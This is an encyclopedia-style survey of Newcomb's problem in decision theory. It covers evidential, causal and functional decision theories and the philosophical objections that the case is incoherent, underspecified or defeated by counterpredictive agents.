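# Objections that Newcomb-like test cases are incoherent or underspecified

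## Newcomb's problem and what it is used to test

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A chooser may take one box or two, but a very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and filled the boxes according to that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. The leading theories of rational choice imply opposite choices in this case, so philosophers have used it and a family of similar cases ever since to test those theories against one another. From early on, some critics have objected that the story contradicts itself, could never happen, leaves out information the chooser would need, or biases the comparison between theories. If they are right, much of the debate between the theories rests on a faulty thought experiment.

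### The story and the two arguments

Gardner's 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's own restatement of the story. A Being has a long record of correct predictions about the chooser and about other people in the same situation. Nozick suggested picturing the Being as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of human psychology. The Being examines the chooser and predicts what she will do. Box 1 holds $1,000. If the Being predicts that she will take only Box 2, it puts $1 million in Box 2. If it predicts that she will take both boxes, or that she will decide by a coin toss or some other random event, it leaves Box 2 empty. She then chooses, knowing all of this except what the Being predicted.

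In Nozick's telling the chooser simply knows what Box 1 contains. Later authors, among them Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, make that box transparent and the other opaque. The Being has become "the Predictor", or "Omega" on internet forums, and the two options have become one-boxing (taking only the opaque box) and two-boxing (taking both). The payoffs are these:

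| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for one-boxing rests on expected value. The Predictor has almost certainly foreseen what the chooser will do, so she will almost certainly leave with $1,000 if she two-boxes and a million if she one-boxes. The argument for two-boxing rests on dominance. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the state of the world. The million is either already in the box or not, and in both cases two-boxing pays $1,000 more, as each column of the table shows.

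Nozick would take both boxes, but he found both arguments powerful and thought the real task was to explain what is wrong with one of them. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both.

Many of them objected to the dominance argument on the grounds that dominance reasoning is safe only if the states of the world are probabilistically independent of the act, and here the box is far more likely to be full if the player one-boxes. Neither choice dominates if the possibilities are instead divided into "the Predictor is right" and "the Predictor is wrong", because two-boxing pays $1,000 against $1,000,000 for one-boxing if the Predictor is right, and $1,001,000 against nothing if the Predictor is wrong. Nozick had considered this restriction in his original essay and rejected it because of cases like the following. A man does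 not know which of two men was his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills its bearers in their mid-thirties and also gives them a taste for scholarship. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but becoming an academic would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that he should therefore choose baseball, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. Act and state are correlated in this case too, yet dominance seems plainly the right guide. Nozick concluded that what matters is whether the act influences the state.

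Not every two-boxer relies on dominance. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells give counterexamples to the causal version of the dominance principle and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

### The formulas, and where they part

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) turn the two arguments into general rules. EDT scores an act by averaging the value of its possible outcomes, weighting each state of the world S by its probability conditional on the act:

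V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × value(A and S)

CDT has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares. In David Lewis's, the weights are the plain, unconditional probabilities of hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what she does:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × value(A and K)

V measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and U measures how effective the act is at getting what the agent wants. The two usually agree, because acts are mostly evidence for the things they cause.

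Now let R be the Predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the choice, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works the EDT figures at R = 0.9:

V(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

V(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be the probability the chooser gives to the opaque box being full, without supposing either choice:

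U(one-box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two-box) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

R no longer appears in the calculation, though it can still affect the result indirectly, through p. A chooser who is sure she will two-box should set p at 0.1, which gives $100,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One who is sure she will one-box should set p at 0.9, which gives $900,000 and $901,000. Two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 for any value of p, so CDT recommends it whatever the Predictor's accuracy.

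The theories disagree even when the Predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. EDT favours one-boxing when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005. This threshold depends on the stakes, and rises to 0.55 if the large prize is only ten times the small one. The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. Nozick noticed this assumption among the many readers who had done the calculation and seen no further difficulty. Finally, the chooser must know nothing about herself that makes the Predictor's general record a poor guide to her own case.

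Nozick did not expect real disagreement at such low accuracies. He supposed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes, and he thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick misjudged people, and observes that philosophers now often set the accuracy at 90 per cent. Many of the objections target a near-perfect Predictor. But EDT and CDT conflict across almost the whole range of accuracies, from 0.5005 up, so an objection that works only near R = 1 does not apply to most of the cases where they conflict.

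EDT's formula uses probabilities conditional on the act being evaluated. Such a probability is usually defined as a ratio with the probability of the act as its denominator, so it is undefined when the agent is certain she will not perform the act. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing only to an agent who has not already ruled it out.

### Theories that choose for every copy

Causal decision theorists can accept that a person who could bind herself to one-boxing before the Predictor examines her should do so, since the binding would cause the Predictor to fill the box. But they deny that one-boxing makes sense afterwards. Some newer theories aim to secure the same advantage without any binding. Timeless decision theory (TDT; Yudkowsky 2010) treats a decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also run, or be represented, elsewhere. Functional decision theory (FDT; Yudkowsky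 and Soares 2017) is closely related. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting its effects wherever that procedure is run or modelled.

A reliable Predictor must have some model of the chooser, whether a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the model to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. An FDT agent who imagines two-boxing therefore also imagines the Predictor's model two-boxing and the opaque box being empty, so she one-boxes. FDT and EDT differ in the smoking lesion problem, which is similar to Nozick's gene story. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Standard EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence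 of having the lesion, whereas FDT advises smoking because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) originated in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which Wei Dai posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2009. Dai considered an AI that can read its own source code and must choose what to output. UDT selects the best mapping from observations to actions, whereas the older theories select the best action given what the agent has observed. The approaches differ when both boxes are transparent and the Predictor fills the large one only if it forecasts that the chooser would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. A chooser who sees the million will take both boxes if she follows CDT or EDT. If she follows FDT, which its authors also prefer to state in terms of mappings, she will leave the $1,000, on the grounds that only people who would do so tend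 to see the million.

FDT faces a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. If a procedure outputs "one-box" on a given input, it is logically impossible for it to output anything else on that input. To evaluate two-boxing, the agent must therefore reason about what would follow from something impossible, and nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to do that. So when FDT's recommendation in a case is unclear, the problem may be with the theory rather than the case.

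### What a test case has to do

To test decision theories against a case, a philosopher works out what each theory recommends and compares the results with some standard. The standard may be a firm judgement about what a sensible person would do, or how well the followers of each theory fare. For the test to work, the theories must disagree about the case, it must be possible for someone to face the choice, the description must settle what each theory recommends, and the standard must not already assume that one of the theories is correct.

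The demand that someone could face the choice prompts two different complaints. One is that the case is *incoherent*, meaning that no possible situation fits the description, however advanced the technology. The other is that it is *impossible in practice*, meaning that the description is consistent but no actual person will ever meet such a Predictor. Neal quotes an example of each as a denial that the problem is "realizable". J. L. Mackie wrote that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies everything the story naturally seems to specify, which is close to a charge of incoherence. Arif Ahmed called the problem science fiction, even with a Predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, which is a claim about what people will encounter. The magazine's readers also raised a mixture of objections. Thirteen of the 148 found the conditions "impossible or inconsistent", a heading that covered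 both physicists worried about signals faster than light and people who thought prediction ruled out free choice. Four more held that the Predictor's existence would imply a logical contradiction.

The distinction matters because no theory can be faulted for what it recommends in a case whose description is inconsistent. If the case is merely unrealistic, however, a defender can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, that a theory of rational choice should cover all possible decision problems, not only likely ones.

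A case is *underspecified* if the story is consistent but fits several different situations, and the theories' verdicts differ between them. Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that a "highly accurate" Predictor might be one who is right about most people, which does not fix how often it is right about two-boxers in particular. Since EDT's calculation needs that number, he thought the answer indeterminate. Neal replies by stipulating the number. Adding a sentence to the story can often fix underspecification in this way, though the added sentence may also decide the answer. Maitzen and Wilson make the much stronger charge that the description leads to a regress and nobody can even understand the problem, in which case adding a sentence would not help.

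Finally, a case can be possible and fully described but still unfair. If a Predictor paid only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, those people would get rich, but nobody would conclude that choosing alphabetically is rational. Causal decision theorists have similarly objected that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the Predictor pays according to the act it predicts, however the chooser arrives at it, and that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. Defenders of one-boxing make the same mistake if they take the one-boxers' winnings to settle what was rational.

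Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that authors regularly declare one theory the winner in Newcomb's problem without defining winning. He measures a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow it. Suppose the Predictor is accurate enough that EDT's followers one-box, and let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast when the population follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT's followers always collect the extra $1,000, but their probability of missing the million is higher by Δ. They do better on average if Δ is below 1,000/1,000,000, or 0.001. A Predictor who works only from age, sex and schooling might have a good record and yet not notice that the population had changed its theory. Then Δ is 0 and CDT wins. If the forecast follows the theory perfectly, Δ is 1 and EDT wins. Both Predictors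 could be called "reliable", so even someone who accepts winnings as the standard needs more information than the usual story includes.

Answering one objection can also strengthen another. Lowering R from near-certainty to 0.9 makes the Predictor much easier to believe in, but as Neal points out, it also allows a chooser to suspect that she is among the tenth of people whom the Predictor gets wrong. A chooser who suspects this can no longer put 0.9 into the formula.

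## Arguments that the problem contradicts itself

The charge that Newcomb's problem contradicts itself usually starts from a Predictor who cannot be wrong. Suppose this Predictor forecast yesterday that the chooser would take both boxes. Nobody can change yesterday's forecast, and the forecast cannot be mistaken, so it seems that she has to take both boxes and that there is no point in asking what she should choose. Don Locke argued like this in 1978. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, quotes him alongside several others who thought the story threatens free will. Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit agreed that free choice would be an illusion here, but thought the chooser must behave as if she had it. George Schlesinger concluded that no such Predictor can exist. Isaac Asimov said he would take both boxes as a vote for free will, although he expected to lose the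 million. (Someone who would pay a million dollars to cast that vote is not really facing Newcomb's problem, because money no longer measures what he wants.)

### Whether a predictable choice can be free

Locke argues that if the Predictor cannot be wrong, the chooser has no say over her act. The forecast lies in the past, so she has no say over it, and because the forecast guarantees the act, she has no say over the act either. Without the premise about time, it would be easy to argue fallaciously that her two-boxing is necessary because, necessarily, she two-boxes if the forecast was two-boxing. The same inference would wrongly show that every widow had to marry, because necessarily every widow once had a spouse.

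Craig replies by distinguishing a Predictor who never errs from one who could not err. If the Predictor merely never errs, the forecast guarantees nothing, and it follows only that the chooser will not do otherwise, though she still could. If the Predictor could not err, as most theists believe of God, Craig instead rejects the premise about the past. God believed that she would take one box because she was going to, and would have believed that she would take both if she had been going to do that. Craig quotes James Cargile's remark that the player "just cannot escape being 'seen' making his free choice".

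This works best for a Predictor who somehow sees the choice itself. Nozick's graduate student from another planet instead measures the chooser's brain beforehand, which raises the worry that her brain has already settled the matter. The usual answer is compatibilism, the view that an act can be free even if earlier causes determine it. For a compatibilist, a choice is free in the ordinary sense if it comes from a person's own wants and reasoning, and would have been different if her reasoning had been different. A Predictor who studies her wants and reasoning does not bypass them. The forecast is right because she thinks the matter over and acts on her conclusion.

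People in online debates have recently extended the objection to Predictors who make mistakes. They argue that if someone can predict your act better than chance, however hard you try to prevent this, then you do not control that act. An example would be losing a $100,000 bet over whether someone can predict which side of the bed you will get out of each morning for a month. On this view, asking what you should do would be as confused as asking what an already wired circuit should output.

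But losing the bet only shows that you are bad at being unpredictable. Someone who keeps losing at rock, paper, scissors to a program that has learned her habits still chooses every throw. The comparison with a circuit is also weaker than it looks. A chess computer runs a fixed program, but there is still a move it should make, and it finds that move by comparing the options. This is true even if another computer has already worked out which move it will pick.

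Philosophers who think that an act is free only if nothing settles it beforehand should accept that an infallible brain-reader is inconsistent with free choice. But a Predictor who is right nine times in ten is consistent with free choice, unless free acts can show no pattern at all. Locke himself allowed for this when he wrote that the Predictor's record suggests either that the chooser has no choice or that the chooser has a freedom he is "unlikely to exercise".

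Schlesinger also argued that one-boxing leads to a contradiction. His argument involves a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whatever the friend sees, she hopes that the chooser will take both boxes, because that adds $1,000. But a well-informed well-wisher always hopes you will do what is in your best interests. So if one-boxing is in the chooser's best interests, it is not in the chooser's best interests to do what is in the chooser's best interests. Craig answers that a friend who sees the million should realise that the chooser is about to take one box, and be glad. A simpler answer is that the best choice depends on what the chooser knows. EDT also tells a chooser who can see the million to take both boxes, but the actual chooser cannot see it. It is odd to prefer one box when you know that you would prefer both after looking inside, whatever you found. Two-boxers can fairly hold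 that against EDT, but it does not make the story inconsistent.

### Mackie's catalogue of explanations

The compatibilist reply assumes a particular account of how the Predictor gets the answer right. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, considered a range of accounts. He calls the Predictor "the seer". The intended story requires, all at once, a choice that is still open, contents that do not causally depend on that choice, and a seer whose success extends to the present player. The table lists the kinds of situation he considered and what each one lacks.

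| How the seer succeeds | Sensible choice | What the intended story loses |
|---|---|---|
| A trapdoor removes the prize if the player reaches for both boxes | One box | Contents that stay put |
| The choice causes the earlier forecast | One box | Causal independence |
| The game repeats, and the seer learns from earlier rounds | One box | Causal independence, since this choice affects later prizes |
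| The seer reads a character that the player could shape beforehand | Become a one-boxer in advance | A decision that comes after the forecast |
| The seer reads character, but players can systematically fool it | Look like a one-boxer, then take both | Reliability |
| The seer hypnotises players into matching the boxes | Both, if the player could | An open choice |
| The seer has an infallible psychology and the player's character cannot change | None, since advice comes too late | An open choice |
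| The seer has been lucky, or uses hypnosis or psychology that occasionally fails | Both boxes | A link between this choice and the forecast |

Mackie concluded that the paradoxical situation, as its inventors intended it, "simply cannot occur". He argued by elimination, so his conclusion is only as strong as his reasons for ruling out each possibility.

The philosopher Huw Price takes backward causation seriously. He told the New Statesman (2025) that if we can affect what the Predictor did, everyone agrees that we should one-box. According to the article, quantum mechanics may allow or even require such influence. Price also has an argument that needs no physics, in which he treats causes as means to ends. He wants the money in the box and one-boxing gets it for him, so one-boxing counts as a cause. If he is right, the usual story contradicts itself, because in it one-boxing is a reliable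 means to the million but not a cause of it. But Nozick's gene case makes this hard to accept. Choosing baseball would be good news about the gene in much the same way, and hardly anyone would call it a means of having had a different father. Price needs some way to tell these cases apart. Craig thinks that Mackie brings in causation where it does not belong. A true statement about tomorrow depends on what happens tomorrow without tomorrow's events causing anything today, and God simply knows which statements are true. That may be so, but the money in the box is a physical thing, and a seer who is not God still needs some way to learn what the player will choose.

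The argument in the row about infallible psychology is weaker than it looks. Mackie assumes that if the player's character determines her choice, a recommendation about what is reasonable cannot also determine it. But suppose she is disposed to follow whatever argument seems best to her. Her choice then depends on the arguments, and a good enough psychologist will have foreseen which she would find convincing.

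The last row matters most, because it includes a psychologist who is usually right and sometimes wrong. Here Mackie does not find that the situation is impossible. He finds that the player should take both boxes, on the grounds that nothing she does now affects the contents. That is the two-boxer's view, and EDT disagrees with it whenever the psychologist's record holds for people who deliberate as the player does. So at this point Mackie has taken a side in the dispute, and has not shown that it has no subject. (Whether any real-life case fits the description is a further question, and José Luis Bermúdez argues that none does.)

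### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

Mackie at least thought that he understood the story. Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can.

The argument begins with a chooser who sees the two boxes but has no belief that a prediction determines what the opaque one contains. She should obviously take both, but she is not yet facing Newcomb's problem. To face it, she must also believe that the Predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. This raises the question of which circumstances the prediction is about. It can't be about circumstances in which she lacks this belief, because then she would trivially take two, so it must be about those in which she believes that the Predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. But this description also ends in "how many boxes she will take", so the same question arises again, however many times the phrase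 is expanded.

Maitzen and Wilson argue that if we stop expanding the phrase, it trivially means "two boxes". The chooser would then believe that the Predictor had forecast two boxes and left the opaque one empty, so she would take both. Since nobody thinks the problem is that easy, they conclude that a proper description of it would be infinitely long and that no finite mind could grasp it. Their argument does not depend on the Predictor's accuracy or method, or on the sums of money. They find a similar regress in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. They say that a player in this game cooperates only if she believes that her opponent will cooperate, and that the opponent cooperates only if he believes that she will.

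One natural response is that the chooser can identify the circumstances by place and time, without knowing everything they include. The Predictor forecasts an event, say the number of boxes that this woman will carry out of this room on Tuesday afternoon. This does not require a list of the event's circumstances, just as a meteorologist can forecast Tuesday's rain without describing the whole atmosphere. The woman will have heard about the forecast by then, but pollsters deal with a similar complication when they allow for the effect of publishing a poll. Maitzen and Wilson insist that "Those circumstances!" does not answer their question, but a room and a date do answer it, and this objection is not among the three they discuss.

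The unexpanded phrase does not have to mean "two boxes" either. If the butler is the murderer, someone can believe that the detective has named the murderer without believing that the detective has named the butler. Likewise, a woman who will take two boxes can believe that the Predictor has forecast the number she will take without believing that the Predictor has forecast two. If she is a convinced two-boxer, she may well work out that the forecast is two, and then she expects an empty box and takes both, which is a comprehensible position.

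It is also doubtful that an endless expansion makes a description unintelligible. Some regresses do refute a theory because they expose a contradiction in it, whatever one thinks about infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives an example from Plato's theory of Forms. Maitzen and Wilson, however, derive an infinitely long phrase, not a contradiction. In the equation x = x/2 + 1, one can keep replacing the x on the right with "x/2 + 1" without ever eliminating it, but the equation still has exactly one solution, which is 2. Game theorists can likewise give a finite description of common knowledge, where both players know the rules, both know that both know them, and so on without end. They describe it as a situation in which both players know the rules and know that they are in that situation. Maitzen and Wilson mention common knowledge in a note,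 and even they are not sure that its regress makes every version of the Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible.

They consider an objection from an anonymous referee, who suggested that every game in game theory involves the same circle, since player A is rational if she chooses the best strategy on the assumption that B is rational, and the same goes for B. They answer that this would be a useless definition of "rational", because nobody could understand it without already knowing what the word means. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the better point behind the objection. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best reply to the other, and checking whether a given pair qualifies involves no regress.

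The Predictor is simpler than an opponent in a game. Yudkowsky worries about a regress among agents who all want to base their decisions on one another's. He has no general way to resolve it, though he thinks symmetry stops it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He does not count Newcomb's problem as a hard case, because the story specifies how the Predictor responds to the chooser's decision.

Maitzen and Wilson also answer an objection that drops the word "prediction" and says only that the chooser thinks the opaque box is probably full given that she one-boxes, and probably empty given that she two-boxes. They reply that she would need a reason to believe this while also believing that her choice has no influence, and that the story of the Predictor supplies that reason. They add that the regress returns anyway. The probability of a full box given one-boxing is defined only if she gives one-boxing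 some chance. But a rational chooser gives it no chance unless she already accepts that one-boxing makes a full box likely, so each belief seems to require the other.

Two beliefs can require each other, however, without either having to come first. Let the chooser give one-boxing a probability of 0.5 and set the Predictor's accuracy at 0.9. Her probabilities are then:

| | Box full | Box empty |
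|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She two-boxes | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The four numbers add up to 1, and the chance of a full box given one-boxing is 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. So she can consistently hold everything that Maitzen and Wilson say she must hold. (Some philosophers deny that she should assign a probability to her own act while deliberating, but that is a different objection.) Their criticism of Terence Horgan can also be answered. He described a gene that makes people choose to smoke "when confronted with the present decision problem". They ask which problem he means, and the answer is the one the smoker is facing.

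### Slezak's cognitive illusion

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, also rejects Maitzen and Wilson's diagnosis, although he agrees that the problem has no right answer. They compared it to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one view seems to mean something but does not. Slezak objects that the Liar is paradoxical because we understand it, since a meaningless sentence could not appear both true and false. He thinks the regress is a symptom of an intelligible circle, in which I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts and the demon predicts whatever I choose, so that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

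On this view, the demon mirrors the chooser, who is playing against herself without noticing. Slezak borrows a comparison from Richard Jeffrey and likens the puzzle to the illusion of M. C. Escher's endless staircase. Jeffrey had done much to develop EDT, but in 2004 he stopped regarding Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem. In a later paper, *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006), Slezak counts him among a handful of "no box" theorists, who think it is a mistake to look for the right choice.

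Nothing in Newcomb's problem gives the chooser a reason to do the opposite of what the Predictor forecast, as the comparison with the Liar requires. If the Predictor forecast two-boxing, the opposite is to take only the opaque box and leave with nothing, which no theory recommends. Even with a flawless Predictor, the story is consistent if the Predictor forecasts one-boxing and the chooser one-boxes, or if it forecasts two-boxing and the chooser two-boxes. If Newcomb's problem resembles any sentence of this kind, it is not the Liar, which has no consistent reading, but "This sentence is true", which can be true or false without contradiction.

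Slezak's formula fits a different story he tells, in which a servant meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death was already expecting him. The servant wants to be wherever Death has not predicted, so any decision gives him a reason to reverse it. According to the *Critical Notice of Jordan Howard Sobel Puzzles for the Will*, Sobel holds that no choice in such a case survives reflection, but that Newcomb's problem has a rational solution. A two-boxer who reflects that the Predictor has probably foreseen her choice still wants to take both boxes.

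Slezak also argues against the common view that the Predictor succeeds because one earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. If that state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the forecast, unless causes can work backwards. If it is an earlier state, the chooser might change her mind afterwards. Slezak thinks that people who accept this possibility have replaced the Predictor with a less powerful one, since the original would foresee the change of mind too. But the possibility only lowers the Predictor's accuracy somewhat, and the theories disagree even when accuracy is well below 1. Slezak also treats the Predictor's success as something we are not allowed to explain, but Nozick didn't rule out explanations and offered one himself.

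Oddly, Slezak then proposes a way to stage the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp would detect the brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer would fill or empty the opaque box accordingly. He thinks the subject would face exactly the same choice problem. A practical difficulty is that the Benjamin Libet experiments he relies on concerned when people move, whereas his machine would have to detect which of two options they will take. Still, if the problem could be staged, it is not much like an Escher staircase, which cannot be built.

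### Coelho's four assumptions

Coelho (2026), in *Newcomb's problem is incoherent*, locates the contradiction in what the chooser knows. The argument concerns a perfectly accurate Predictor and uses four assumptions:

1. The chooser knows that the forecast matches her choice.
2. She knows that she will do whatever she thinks best.
3. She knows which option she thinks best.
4. She does not know what the Predictor forecast.

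If she thinks one-boxing is best, she knows that she will one-box and therefore that the Predictor forecast one-boxing, so she knows the forecast after all. Coelho adds that once she knows the million is there, two-boxing seems best again. If she thinks two-boxing is best from the start, she also knows the forecast. We therefore have to drop one of the four assumptions, and Coelho thinks that if we drop any of them, we no longer have Newcomb's problem.

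The derivation is valid, but the story does not require all four assumptions to hold at the same moment. When the chooser starts to deliberate, she does not know which option she will think best. By the time she knows, she may well be able to infer the forecast. In the story, she cannot see inside the opaque box and nobody tells her what it contains, but she can reach a conclusion about the contents without either. If the Predictor is right nine times in ten, that inference gives her only 90 per cent confidence, so she can know her own choice and the Predictor's accuracy and still not know the forecast.

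Coelho then argues that two-boxing becomes best once the agent has inferred that the box is full. This would persuade a follower of CDT, who favoured two-boxing anyway, but it should not persuade a follower of EDT. The agent's confidence that the box is full rests on her intention to take only that box. If she gave up that intention, she would lose the evidence and would have to think the box probably empty. If she had instead seen the money inside, she could change her mind and take the extra $1,000 while remaining confident that the box was full.

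## Arguments that a free agent can defeat any predictor

Someone who knows what a Predictor has forecast can do the opposite. Coelho's chooser came close to this when she inferred the forecast from her own intention, but a more determined chooser might try to learn the forecast just to prove it wrong. If anyone could do that to any predictor, it seems the Predictor in Newcomb's problem could not exist. The argument rests on a short, valid proof, so the dispute is about whether the chooser in Newcomb's problem meets the proof's conditions.

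### A lamp that makes every forecast false

Suppose an engineer builds a lamp with a keyboard. At 11:59 someone types in a forecast of whether the lamp will be on or off at noon, and the circuit makes sure that the lamp is in the opposite state at noon.

| Forecast typed in | Lamp at noon | Is the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| "On" | Off | No |
| "Off" | On | No |

The forecaster will be wrong whatever she types. Knowing more about the circuit, or about the rest of physics, would not help her, because the table covers everything she could type. This is a *diagonal argument*. It proves that no predictor is right about every agent, by describing an agent that consults the prediction and does the opposite. A machine or person that behaves like the lamp is called a *counterpredictive device*.

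A forecast can be correct even if it is fed into the device whose behaviour it predicts. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write the forecaster's task as the equation P = f(P), where P is the forecast and f is the device's response to it. They think such equations generally have no solution. But a device with two outputs can respond in only four ways: it can always come on, always stay off, do what the forecast says, or do the opposite. Only the last of these makes every forecast wrong. With n options, the share of possible response rules that defeat every forecast is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is always below 37 per cent.

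A program can play the same trick without a keyboard if it contains a copy of the predictor. Vladimir_Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls this the diagonal step. In Newcomb's problem the program would work like this:

1. Run the Predictor's program on a description of yourself.
2. If the result is "one box", take both.
3. If the result is "both boxes", take one.

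Any forecast that the Predictor's program produces about this agent is wrong. The program can avoid error only by never producing a forecast, which could easily happen. If the Predictor runs the agent to make its forecast, and the agent starts by running the Predictor, neither run finishes.

Alan Turing used essentially this construction in 1936 to show that the halting problem has no general solution. The problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. Then someone could write a program D that runs H on D itself, loops forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

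*Execution architectures for program algebra* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2006) reduces this proof to a program that asks a forecaster whether the rest of the program will stop, and then does the opposite. No forecaster limited to "true" and "false" can answer correctly, but one with a third answer, "meaningless", can avoid error. (The program then stops, although the forecaster could not have correctly predicted this.) The paper also describes a very limited programming language in which no program can work out which of the others stop, although this is easy to work out from outside the language. So the proof depends on the program having access to the forecaster's answer about it, not on the power of the machines.

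### Scriven and his critics

Philosophers were arguing about whether a free agent can defeat any predictor before Newcomb's problem appeared in print. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, began with predictions that defeat themselves. In one example, an insurance agent turns down a driver with a terrible record. The agent never announces a prediction, but the driver works out that the agent expects another accident, and so drives more carefully.

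Scriven turned this into a theorem about a rational chooser who cares more about falsifying any prediction of her choice than about which option she ends up with. She also knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies. If that information implied that she would pick a certain option, she would work that out and pick another, so the information would have implied something false. Hence no predictor can correctly infer her choice from it. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because she can reproduce it for herself.

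One might reply that if the predictor knew everything about the agent, she would be unable to do otherwise. Scriven answered with an experiment. Someone guesses aloud whether Scriven will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. Each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an omniscient predictor would have announced. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is less than one in a thousand, so Scriven has almost certainly defied an omniscient forecast at least once. But he accepted that a computer could easily be contrary in the same way, so his result has little to do with free will.

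In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven had assumed, without noticing, that the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing power at once. His result is interesting only if the predictor has enough to finish its calculation, since otherwise it fails for an ordinary reason that more computing power would fix. The chooser also needs enough to finish reproducing that calculation. But the more calculating one of them does, the more the other needs to do. Suppose the chooser can carry out 1,000 steps before she has to choose. A predictor that can carry out 100,000 may be able to follow her whole deliberation and see what she does when she runs out of time. A chooser with ten million steps could reproduce that predictor's work and defy it, but a more powerful predictor could follow her in turn. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason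 to believe that both could ever have enough at once.

Lewis and Richardson therefore accepted that for any predictor there could be a chooser who defeats it, but not that there could be a chooser who defeats every predictor. Scriven wanted the stronger claim, but his comparison with Gödel's theorem fits the weaker one better. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system of a certain strength leaves some statement unprovable, which need not be the same statement for every system. Lewis and Richardson also considered a chooser who may postpone her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. If the predictor could do the same, each would wait for the other and neither would ever finish. They did not think endless calculation was possible even in principle.

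### What has to give way

The argument fell out of fashion after the 1970s, and Rummens and Cuypers helped to revive it. It now usually concerns a deterministic universe, in which the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew both and could therefore foresee everything. What happens if this intelligence has to type its forecast into the lamp?

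Rummens and Cuypers think that the predictor knows what the lamp will do but cannot correctly reveal it. They require the predictor to commit itself at a fixed time that leaves the device long enough to react, so it no longer matters which calculates faster. Suppose that a predictor which finds no right answer types "off" by default. The lamp will then come on, and everyone, including the predictor, can work this out. The predictor could write "on" on a hidden piece of paper and be right, but typing "on" would make it false. Rummens and Cuypers explain this by saying that a forecast is itself a physical event. The laws already fix both what the predictor types and what the lamp does, so requiring the two to match is an extra condition, and nothing guarantees that it will be met. An observer outside the universe would not have this difficulty, because her forecast would not affect the lamp.

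Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, denies that anything inside the universe could know as much as Laplace's intelligence. Even a long list of past events does not settle what happens next unless it is complete, because something missing from it might interfere. For example, since nothing travels faster than light, the predictor at 11:59 cannot yet have any information about a disturbance half a light minute away, which could still reach the lamp before noon.

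This may well be true, and it helps Ismael show that determinism does not lead to contradiction. But it does not explain why the forecast fails. A technician who has the wiring diagram and knows nothing about distant space will get the lamp wrong every time, and so would a predictor who knew everything. Ismael also says that a forecast can be one of the causes of the event it predicts, and in the lamp's case that seems to be enough to explain the failure.

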